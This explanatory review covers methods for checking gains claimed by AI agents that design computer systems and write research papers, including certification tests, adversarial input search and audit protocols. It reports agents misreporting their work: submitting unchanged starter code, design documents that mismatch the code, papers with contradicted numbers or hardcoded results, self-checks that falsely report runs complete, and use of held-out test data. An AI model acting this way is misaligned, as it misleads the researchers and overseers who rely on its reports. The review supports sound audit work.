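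A negative result also guarantees an improvement relative to the best possible design. On any workload,

candidate − optimum = (baseline − optimum) + (candidate − baseline)

where each term is a cost. The average of the worst 5% of a sum can never exceed the sum of the two separate worst-5% averages, because the two parts may have their worst cases on different workloads. So if the worst-5% average of the last bracket is negative, the candidate's worst shortfalls from the optimum are smaller on average than the baseline's. Nobody has to compute the optimum, which for many of these problems would take far too long.

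The GPU rules were safer but had a much lower average gain. This trade-off did not appear on two other tasks, where TAILOR's average gains were larger than those from optimising the average directly, by 14% for packing virtual machines onto servers and 66% for choosing server locations.

After a search, Karimi and colleagues fix the winning design and run it on about 28,000 new workloads. They certify the design if, with 99% confidence, its average over the worst 5% of workloads shows an improvement. Across seven problems, 24 of 35 searches produced a design that passed. On one problem, packing tasks onto machines as they arrive, all five searches produced designs that improved the overall average, but none passed.

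On some problems, no design can pass. In an eighth problem, dividing jobs among identical machines, the baseline was already optimal on at least 35.5% of workloads. A new design could at best match it on those, so the average gain over the worst 5% of workloads could never be above zero. The researchers discovered this before running a search, by comparing the baseline's results with a simple lower bound.

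The certificate covers only the kind of workload that the test sampled, so it may not hold if traffic changes. It also covers only the quality of the answers, not running time, and many of the rules for choosing server locations exceeded their time limit when tested on unseen workloads.

TAILOR's tests also show that designing against the worst cases of small problems does not reliably help on large ones. The researchers ran a second set of searches to shrink the largest known shortfall on instances small enough to solve exactly. In traffic engineering, the problem Robusta addresses, the resulting designs did about as well as TAILOR's on larger instances. In the packing problem where certification failed, they did worse than the baseline on 11% of workloads, compared with 0.08% for TAILOR's designs.

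### Searching for the inputs that break a system

In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (October 2026), Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues studied systems in which a language model makes the decisions itself instead of writing a program to make them. One such system, LMTE, splits traffic among network paths. They trained it on 20,000 synthetic traffic patterns until its accuracy on held-out patterns exceeded 99.5%.

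They then used a tool called LENS to search for traffic that LMTE would handle badly. LENS starts with a valid traffic pattern, changes some of the demands, and measures the gap between the traffic LMTE routes and the most that any routing could carry. It learns which changes widen the gap through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). After finding a bad pattern, it holds constant the demands that contribute most to the gap and keeps adjusting the others.

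The worst pattern LENS found left a gap equal to 57.5% of the network's total link capacity, but that pattern could include demands far larger than any in the training data. A second search capped each demand at the largest one in training, and total demand at the largest training total, and still found a gap of 15.4%. In another system, which assigns jobs to GPUs, the largest gap on the test set was 4 units of throughput. LENS found a gap of more than 100, even though it had to stay close to the training examples.

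Systems other than language models also have this weakness. Teal, a traffic system based on a different kind of neural network, also exceeded 99.5% accuracy on its test set, and LENS found gaps of 64.7% without limits and 9.4% with them. On Microsoft's hand-written heuristic, LENS found a gap as large as the provable worst case. LENS only needs to run a system and score the result, so researchers could also use it on a scheduler that an automated research system evolved.

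This kind of search shows how bad a failure can be but not how often it will happen, because a traffic pattern can stay within all the limits and still never occur in a real network. TAILOR's approach measures how often losses occur on recorded workloads and how large they are on average, but it can miss a rare, severe failure that the recordings do not contain.

### Overfitting and deliberate specialisation

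A design that does badly on unfamiliar workloads can still suit a company that runs one workload all day. Gupta and colleagues argue that designers have favoured general policies partly because each new policy took so much human effort to design. If a search takes two days, a separate policy for every important program becomes realistic.

A specialised design keeps its gain on new data from the workload it was made for, while an overfitted design loses its gain even there because it relies on chance features of one recording. Testing on unrelated programs cannot separate the two, since both may do badly. A specialised design should be tested on a later recording of the same service, as TAILOR did with its GPU rules.

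ArchAgent's most specialised result has not had such a test. Gupta and colleagues tuned 13 of Policy31's settings, such as thresholds and bonus sizes, separately for each SPEC workload, which added 1.5% to the average speed. They tuned and scored each version on the same billion instructions. They could always fall back on the original settings, so tuning could not lower any score, and settings that suited only an accident of the trace would still have counted as a gain.

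The 1.5% is therefore a fair measure of how much tuning can help when a program runs exactly as it did during tuning. Tuning the settings on one part of a program, or one input, and measuring them on another would show how much it helps in practice. A real chip would also need adjustable settings and software that recognises which program is running. Google's traces could support a similar check on Policy62, using other recordings of the same 11 services.

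A design specialised for particular workloads can eventually become a bad fit as those workloads change, even if it passed every test at first. Its owner therefore has to keep measuring it against a general policy.

### Evidence from running systems

The best evidence from real machines concerns a request router. *Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system in which one agent proposes designs, runs experiments and analyses the results while another questions its reasoning. The researchers asked the system to improve how a group of four GPUs serves a language model. They compared against the usual rule, which sends each new request to the GPU with the shortest queue.

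In the simulator, the agent found that about a quarter of the requests had to start again. A GPU needs more memory as an answer gets longer, and when it runs out, the serving software drops the newest request and loses the work done on it. To prevent this, the agent kept some memory free on each GPU and held new requests in a common queue until there was room. It then added a rule that puts short prompts first. The best router from these searches cut the average response time by a factor of 2.2 in simulation.

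Hamadanian and colleagues then built Glia's routing strategy into an open-source serving system and ran it on four real GPUs of the type they had simulated, with the same language model and average request rate. They measured slowdown, a request's response time divided by the time it would take with no other load. The router reduced slowdown by a factor of more than 4.5.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the router works twice as well in reality as in simulation. Suppose a new router cuts the waiting time of two requests from ten seconds to one.

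| | Time without load | Response time before | Response time after | Slowdown before | Slowdown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 1 s | 11 s | 2 s | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Long request | 30 s | 40 s | 31 s | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 25.5 s | 16.5 s | 6.2 | 1.5 |

In this invented case, the average response time falls by a factor of 1.5 and the average slowdown by a factor of 4.1, although only the measure differs. Both of Glia's results show that the router is much better than the baseline, but they do not show whether the simulator overstated or understated the gain. Hamadanian and colleagues say only that the trends were similar and the numbers were not identical.

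For the test on real machines, the researchers also switched off the reuse of work between requests that begin with the same text. Many commercial routers rely on this reuse, so the gain over such a router could be smaller. The researchers note that their design helps less when memory is plentiful and requests are short. The same paper reports that combining the router with a new batch scheduler and a new rule for adding and removing GPUs cut GPU hours by 40%, but that figure comes from simulation.

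The evidence for the Berkeley group's load balancer is less complete, because Cheng and colleagues timed real code but used a simulator to measure how well it balanced the load. Showing that users benefit would require comparing the new code with the old in a working service.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling policy is the most widely deployed of these designs, but its 0.7% gain in utilisation is a single figure from Google, which owns the machines. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or tell from that figure alone how much of any simulated gain carried over to the real machines.

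The developers themselves measured all three of these gains, and none of the figures here compares simulated and real results for the same quantity. The figures are also too few and too different to give a typical ratio between simulated and real gains. In the Berkeley group's database work, an evolved cache policy kept its advantage when the researchers built it into PostgreSQL, but policies for choosing indexes, which the search had optimised for estimated cost, lost theirs when real queries ran.

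Processor designs are harder to check, because a full test requires a chip. Speed depends on the clock rate as well as IPC, but ChampSim measures only IPC. If Policy31's extra logic slowed the clock by 0.9%, its 0.9% gain over Mockingjay would disappear. Gupta and colleagues recommend simulators derived from the circuit description, some of which run on reconfigurable chips to save time. Combined with chip-design tools, these could also estimate clock speed, area and power before the chip is made.

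## How can someone outside the run check a reported gain?

The researchers who ran the searches also made nearly all the measurements described so far. An outsider, such as a reviewer or an engineer thinking of adopting a design, starts with a paper and whatever files its authors released, and those files determine which checks are possible.

### What a report has to include

| What to publish | Why an outsider needs it |
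|---|---|
| Code for the design and the baseline | To run both, and to compare the design with its description |
| Simulator version and build options | ArchAgent's false 3% gain arose in a build without assertions |
| Workloads, with run lengths and warm-up | The choice of traces can change which policy wins |
| Baseline settings | A badly configured baseline makes any new design look good |
| Number of candidates tried | To estimate how much of the gain could be luck |
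| Failed and repeated runs | To see whether the reported run was typical |
| The output behind each number | To check that the number measures what the report says it does |

Authors can easily leave out the number of candidates and the failed runs, because the finished design shows no trace of them. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests that found this kind of after-the-fact selection in two open-source research systems, along with leaked test data, unsuitable benchmarks and misused metrics.

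A link from a reported number to the run's output has to identify both the run and the quantity. For a response time of 188 milliseconds, the link would give the run's identifier, the file, and the field that holds the value. If the report calculates "6% faster" from 188 and 200, it should also give the formula.

### Keeping the official score away from the agent

ArchEval builds some of these checks into its benchmark. The agent works in its own workspace and submits designs through a small set of commands. A separate program runs each design in an isolated container, which holds the official simulator, workloads and baseline, and returns either a measurement or a specific failure, such as a build error or a timeout. The agent may be able to modify a local copy of the simulator, but results from that copy don't count. Another program checks that each run used the intended simulator image,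 baseline and limits, so that scores are comparable.

This prevents an agent from editing the scoring code or weakening the baseline, but it does not establish that the agent designed what it submitted or that the design matches its description. To check those two things, Wang and colleagues kept logs of commands, file changes, build output and results, and found two problems that the scores did not show.

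Gemini 3.5 Flash, working without a simulator, submitted the starter code unchanged in two of six programming tasks. The official scores were correct for that code but did not reflect any design work by the agent. Comparing the submitted files with the starter files byte by byte revealed this with almost no effort.

In another run, Gemma 4 31B's design document described a Gshare branch predictor, which guesses the outcome of a branch from a single table indexed using recent branch history. But the submitted code implemented a tournament predictor, which uses an extra table to choose between two predictors. Anyone working from the document would have built a different design from the one that was scored.

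OpenAI's Codex logged its local commands in a different form from the other agents' tool, so Wang and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.5 out of their count of how agents used the simulator. The logs also can't show how common such behaviour is, because there was only one run per agent, task and setting.

### What went wrong in 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Carnegie Mellon and its partners, gives rates, though for computational science rather than computer systems. The researchers asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Most of the original papers had an author at a US national laboratory, and the original authors set the direction for the follow-ups and the conditions for success. The agents were given these conditions, had no time limit, and had to submit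 their code and logs with their papers.

GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times against a list of specific questions. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers whether the paper reports the work honestly. The 21 that passed this check came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

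| Problem found | Submissions, of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

A paper could fail over a fairly small discrepancy. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the same judgments, lists typical failures, including a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320 and one that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The judgments covered about 18 integrity questions per submission, and one failure was enough to fail the paper. If a paper had a 95% chance of passing each question independently, it would pass all 18 only 40% of the time. But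 a looser rule that allowed up to 10% of the answers to be failures would have passed only 31 papers instead of 21, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passing papers.

The result also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same questions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The figure of 114 is therefore less certain than the finding that the OpenAI agents' papers were the cleanest. Both judges agreed on that finding, so it was not simply GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company's models.

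An agent's own checks are weak evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its list of runs included them at only one. It used the same list in the program it wrote to check that everything had finished, so the program reported all 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 runs they read by hand.

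### How well do automated auditors find errors?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 211 reported results from 18 submissions by hand, and found that 53 had no proper support in the files. In 47 of those 53 cases, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported an overhead of 1.57 times, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step took.

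A program that only looks for the number in the output would miss nearly all such errors, so the researchers wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered values, and certifies the number only if the true value scores above a threshold and higher than all the altered ones. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim with the three closest matches and asked whether the claim had support.

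| Check | Unsupported numbers flagged (detection) | Supported numbers flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the result files | 6% | 0% |
| Checker that compares the surrounding words | 87% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | about 5% |

These rates count a number as flagged whenever a method did not accept it. The sample deliberately included many numbers the checker could certify, so the checker's false-alarm rate across whole papers would be higher, at about 65%. Its certificates are more useful than its refusals, since 78 of the 85 numbers it certified had proper support. Accepting only numbers that pass both the checker and Claude is safer still. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of 52 such numbers had support.

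In *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues took 50 claims from an automated research run on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better, so they knew which claims were false. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the false claims, either with the run's records or with the report alone. They ran the test with five different selections of claims to alter.

They scored the auditor with the F1 measure, which combines detection and false alarms:

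F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*)

where *T* is the number of planted errors found, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of errors missed. With DiscoveryAgent's records, the average F1 was 0.965. With 25 planted errors, that leaves room for only about two mistakes per 50 claims, so the auditor found at least 93% of the errors and falsely flagged at most about 7% of the true claims. With the report alone, F1 fell to 0.268, which means it found only about four to eight of the 25 errors.

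The organisation of the records mattered too. In the records of another system, Kosmos, 44.3% of the data had measurements in one colour band, but the altered report gave 58.7%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the true value was in a second file that the main summary pointed to. Planted errors like this may be easier to find than natural ones, since each contradicts a specific record.

Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the full research records and an AI auditor to search them, and found an average of 3.5. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the records and how much from the AI. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because some findings that matched no planted error may have been real flaws.

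None of these experiments isolates the benefit of rerunning code. The clearest case for it is the re-evaluation of "performant" programs mentioned earlier, where repeated timing failed to confirm most of the labels. Reading a manuscript could not have shown this. But rerunning can also miss problems. When DiscoveryAgent worked on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an audit agent traced some of its stored predictions to a download of the held-out test data. Rerunning the final code with those predictions would have reproduced the inflated score. The team returned to a state saved before the download and continued under tighter controls.

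### The Discovery Certification Protocol

These audits compare a report with its records. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a protocol that also tests whether the agent's experiments were necessary for the result. One task in the paper was to choose four indexes for an SQLite database so that common queries would need less work.

Before the search, the researchers register the task, model, budget, baseline, scoring rules and statistical tests. The agent then does its research and commits to one result before anyone sees the final score. The audit that follows has up to three stages, which the protocol calls gates.

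Gate 1 measures the result on sealed data. The lower end of the confidence interval for its gain over the baseline must reach a minimum set in advance. The SQLite agent's indexes cut the number of operations inside the database engine by 88.55%, well above the required 50%. This figure does not measure running time.

Gate 2 gives fresh agents the same model, starting information, budget and web pages, but not the first agent's history or any new measurements. If even one of them matches the result to within a small tolerance, by any valid method, the protocol rejects the claim that the result depended on the research. Suppose each fresh agent has a probability *p* of success. The chance that *n* agents all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so if none succeeds, the upper limit on *p* with 99% confidence is

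1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

The limit is 4.7% for the 96 agents in the SQLite audit. Ning and colleagues also gave 45 control agents the best answer to show that the set-up could record a success, and all 45 submitted it correctly.

In the optional Gate 3, pairs of agents continue from the same saved point, one with real measurements and the other with uninformative feedback. To pass, the real measurements must improve results by at least a set margin. A separate check, on problems where the starting information is sufficient, tests whether two kinds of uninformative feedback have the same effect.

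| Task | Result | Score needed to match it | Best fresh agent | Matches with real feedback | Gate 2 | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite indexes | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 30 of 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Simulated catalyst | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | 30 of 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Yacht data | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 9 of 30 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| Radar data | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 16 of 30 | Pass | Inconclusive |
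| Device calibration | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.713 | Not run | Pass | Not run |
| Knapsack puzzle | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.936 | Not run | Fail | Not run |

No agent given uninformative feedback matched the result in any of the four tasks that reached Gate 3. The yacht and radar passes at Gate 2 are less impressive than they look. The agent had to estimate the performance of 16 versions of a data-analysis program, and its score included eight values it had measured. The fresh agents had none of these measurements, so they started far behind.

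Gate 1 matters most to someone deciding whether to adopt a design. The knapsack solution, for example, is still better than its baseline, even though a fresh agent did slightly better without the research. Gates 2 and 3 matter when the claim is that an agent discovered something through its experiments. None of the gates would detect a simulator exploit if the sealed test used the same faulty simulator.

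The protocol also has not been tested independently. Ning and colleagues ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. The SQLite result was initially inconclusive at Gate 3, then passed after they corrected how their software applied a registered rule. In another task, they loosened a rule after seeing the Gate 2 scores, which turned an inconclusive result into a pass. They disclose both changes and label the second analysis exploratory.

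### A worked audit

Suppose an agent searches through 800 candidates and reports that a new scheduler cuts a web service's tail latency by 6%. Tail latency is the response time that the slowest 1% of requests exceed. In the simulator, it fell from 200 to 188 milliseconds on average across 20 workloads. An outsider could check this claim in steps, starting with those that take the least effort.

| Check | Cost | Result that would end the inquiry | Claim if it passes |
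|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 200 and 188 to their output files | 10 minutes | No such output, or 188 measures something else | The search recorded a 6% cut |
| Read the code and both configurations | 2 hours | Unchanged starter code, or a handicapped baseline | The comparison was set up fairly |
| Rerun both designs with assertions on, and count requests | 5 hours | A different result, or missing requests | The 6% is reproducible in this simulator |
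| Time the scheduler's own code | 1 day | It adds 12 milliseconds or more per request | The gain exceeds the scheduler's own delay |
| Run both on 20 new workloads | 3 days | No gain distinguishable from noise | The gain is verified in simulation |
| Run both on real servers | 3 weeks | No gain distinguishable from noise | The gain is real on these servers, under this load |

The first check takes minutes and could end many inquiries, because 85 of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The check might show that the 188 is the figure for a single workload, or the time that the slowest 5% of requests exceed.

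Counting requests is especially important for tail latency. If a simulator reports the 99th-percentile latency for a million requests, 10,000 of them are slower than the reported time. If the scheduler then drops the slowest 2,000 and the simulator leaves them out of its statistics, 998,000 remain, and the new 99th percentile is the time that 9,980 of them exceed. Before the change, 11,980 requests exceeded that time. The reported figure now marks the slowest 1.2% of the original requests instead of the slowest 1%, which could look like a 6% improvement even if no request finished sooner.

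Timing the scheduler matters because many simulators treat its decisions as instantaneous. If choosing the next request takes 12 milliseconds longer than before, the gain disappears.

Suppose the new workloads show an average cut of 4%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 6.5%. The outsider should report 4% rather than 6%, because the search could have picked the 6% result partly by luck. If the real servers then show 3%, the outsider should report a 3% cut on that hardware and traffic.

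A failed check invalidates only the claim being checked. If the baseline had the wrong settings, the authors can correct them and report a new figure. An outsider can skip the later checks when a weaker claim is enough. Someone choosing which of five designs to study further may need only the first three checks, while a company about to change thousands of servers needs all six.

### Objections to all this checking

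Checking can cost far more than searching. The SQLite agent's research cost about $0.30, and the complete audit cost $61. But only three of the audit's 504 model sessions belonged to the original research, and nearly all the others tested whether an agent needed the experiments. Scoring the finished indexes on the sealed workload required no model sessions. When the research is long, checking can take a small fraction of the time. Lee and colleagues' agents spent 1,943 hours producing their papers, and the automated judge spent 63 hours on them, about 3% as long. The judge examined existing records, so a full rerun would have added to that time. It makes sense to begin with the least demanding check that could refute the claim and to stop when the remaining doubt no longer affects the decision.

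Another worry is that agents, or the companies that train them, will learn to pass any fixed protocol. Knowing the rules has not been enough so far, since most agents in *Into the Unknown* failed despite receiving the conditions in advance. But some results suggest how it could happen. The judge considered only two or three questions about each paper's reported numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on all of Opus 5.5's numbers, the checker certified 14%, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. They suggest that Opus 5.5 may report its headline figures more carefully than the rest, though they have not confirmed this. An agent could also fool the checker by writing invented results to a well-labelled file.

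The best defence is for an auditor to publish the rules of the audit but choose which numbers to trace and which workloads to run only after the authors have submitted everything. The auditor can also rerun some experiments instead of trusting the submitted files. Someone independent should hold the sealed tests, because the people running an audit can also bend its rules, even with good intentions.

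Checking agents' papers this closely may seem unfair, because reviewers rarely do the same for human papers, which also contain many errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that used a program called statcheck to recompute about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. That figure is not comparable with the 84% of agent papers that failed in *Into the Unknown*, because statcheck tests only whether a paper's statistics agree with each other. Lee and colleagues did not run their integrity check on human papers, so their study cannot show whether agents are worse.

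The worked audit would suit a human-designed scheduler equally well, so it is fair to apply the same checks to both. It still makes sense to ask for fuller records from agents, because a reader can ask a human author which run produced a number, but an agent's session may have ended long before the question comes up.
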